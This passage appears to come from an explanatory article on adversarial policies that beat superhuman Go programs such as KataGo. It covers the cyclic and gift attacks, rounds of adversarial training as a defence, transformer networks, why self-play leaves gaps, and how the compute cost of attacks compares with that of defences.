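Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Others have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An attacker can therefore learn the weakness from an open program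 and use it on a closed one.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. He later added positions that other players had found, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary eventually stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still using a version of the cyclic attack.

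In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used further training to produce a cyclic adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built almost the same shape inside every ring, which suggests that the defence had narrowed the range of attacks that worked.

The researchers also started from a much earlier adversary and found a different weakness in the same network. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot retake the point because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's groups that seemed lost survives. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much weaker above about 1,000 visits.

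Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues responded with another adversary, which builds larger, elongated rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. By then KataGo had begun releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their modified software could not yet run them.

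### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used a fixed set of positions between updates. Tseng and colleagues also tried a method closer to the minimax training loop, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, they trained the defender against a frozen adversary, then trained the adversary against the updated defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

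At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on and also beat earlier adversaries. But after nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its rings enclosed a smaller group than before. A person would recognise the same trick and respond in the same way, but the defender had apparently learned to recognise particular shapes.

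The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight made slow progress and could beat only opponents that searched very little, so the defender had little to learn from them. This may have limited the defence, much as a weak inner attack limits adversarial training on images.

Two further adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate defenders, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence thus protected against some attacks when the program searched enough. It also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, where the original network beat the final defender in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go partly because playing well does not inherently conflict with being hard to exploit, so this loss came from the training rather than the game.

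### A transformer in place of convolutions

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program with a transformer, whose layers can each compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated the program's strength at 65,536 visits as slightly above the highest human rating on record, and it won two of three games against professionals.

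The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits without having trained on it. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also did well against a small convolutional program trained the same way as the transformer, so the adversary was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

Tseng and colleagues built a cyclic position on an 11 × 11 board that Black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered this to 1.7%, which was about right. The network can compare all parts of a board this small, so the error is evidence against distance as the explanation, though a much deeper transformer might still do better.

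*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network with both convolutional and transformer layers in 720 games against the cyclic adversary. The attack succeeded less often than against a purely convolutional network. The mixed network was still vulnerable even though it had learned only from human games, which suggests that self-play isn't the only kind of training that can leave this weakness, perhaps because large rings are also rare in human games.

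### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play is itself a minimax procedure, in which each player learns to beat an opponent that is also improving. In a zero-sum game, it ideally ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player at equilibrium has the best possible worst-case result, so an adversary could not exploit it. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to this equilibrium, but they require each player to find a best reply among all possible strategies.

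Beating its own past versions is a much weaker condition for a program to meet. Suppose a game has three strategies. The expert beats the novice, the trickster beats the expert, and the novice beats the trickster. A program that starts as a novice and improves by self-play becomes an expert. It then beats every earlier version of itself and plays evenly against a copy of itself. If the trickster's strategy never appears in training, nothing pushes the program to change, although it would lose every game to a trickster.

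Amateurs, KataGo and the cyclic adversary form the same kind of cycle. In the three-strategy game the cycle is unavoidable, and a player can protect itself only by randomising. Go is different because both players see the whole board. A program with KataGo's skill that also captured the group inside the ring would beat both the amateurs and this adversary. The cycle comes from KataGo's mistakes, so better training could in principle remove it.

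Ordinary self-play gives such mistakes little weight. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the 2022 KataGo network had trained on about 3 × 10⁹. A network can generalise to positions it has never seen, but there is no guarantee that it will do so correctly. If a misjudgement loses one self-play game in 100,000, correcting it raises the average win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, even though an adversary that could cause the misjudgement in every game would always win.

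A program can also be at a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to its play do not help but a very different strategy would. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even against such a program, because the adversary starts from random weights, far from the victim's way of playing. Tseng and colleagues found some support for this in Go. When they started an adversary from KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo did not improve in 50 million training steps, while their other adversaries had clearly progressed by then.

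Training against a more varied population may close some gaps. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeatedly adds a best reply to a growing collection of strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared PSRO and a league of competing agents with a policy trained for a single player. The population methods were usually harder to exploit, but a PPO opponent eventually won more than half its games against every policy, so none had reached an exact equilibrium. A policy's distance from equilibrium depends on how far the opponent's win rate exceeded half.

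### What an attack costs

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that a defence need not stop every attack if it makes attacks take too much computation to be practical. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that beating the defended programs took more computation than beating undefended KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

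The table tests this with Tseng and colleagues' estimates, in days of work by one V100 graphics card (GPU-days). Each attacker after the first builds on an earlier one, so its total includes the earlier training:

| Program | Program's total training | Attacker's total training | Attacker's latest training | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 visits |
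| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 293 | 75% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 1,005 | 59% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 409 | 78% at 65,536 |

The totals support the reply, since every attacker on a defended KataGo needed more training than the original attacker and won less often at 4,096 visits. The nine-round experiment also supports it, as the first attack took 238 GPU-days and progressed to opponents using 1,024 visits, while the last took 1,005 GPU-days and reached only 512 visits.

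But attacks did not keep needing more compute as KataGo's adversarial training continued. The latest attack took 293 GPU-days to train, down from 1,155 for the December attack, and its win rate was 75%, up from 47%, even though the May 2024 network had received almost five times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attack was slow because of its training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring, so three runs are too few to establish a trend. Against the nine-round defender at 256 visits, an adversary that started from an early checkpoint passed a 60% win rate after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

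Comparing an attack's compute with that of KataGo's whole training also exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because most of that training made KataGo stronger at ordinary Go. Training the network used about 18,400 GPU-days between the start of its adversarial training and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to games from hand-made positions, the defence used about 55 GPU-days, less than any attack in the table.

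That figure leaves out the compute other people used to discover the attacks. In the nine-round experiment, Tseng and colleagues had to train both sides. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while the eight attacks it trained on after the original took 4,109. The final attacker then took another 1,005, less than a quarter of the total for the defender and those eight attacks. Methods that find weaknesses with less compute could help defenders, though attackers could use them too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't train an adversary but instead searches for situations that a policy handles badly.

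A person may be able to copy a known attack without a GPU. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the narrow cyclic attack against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.
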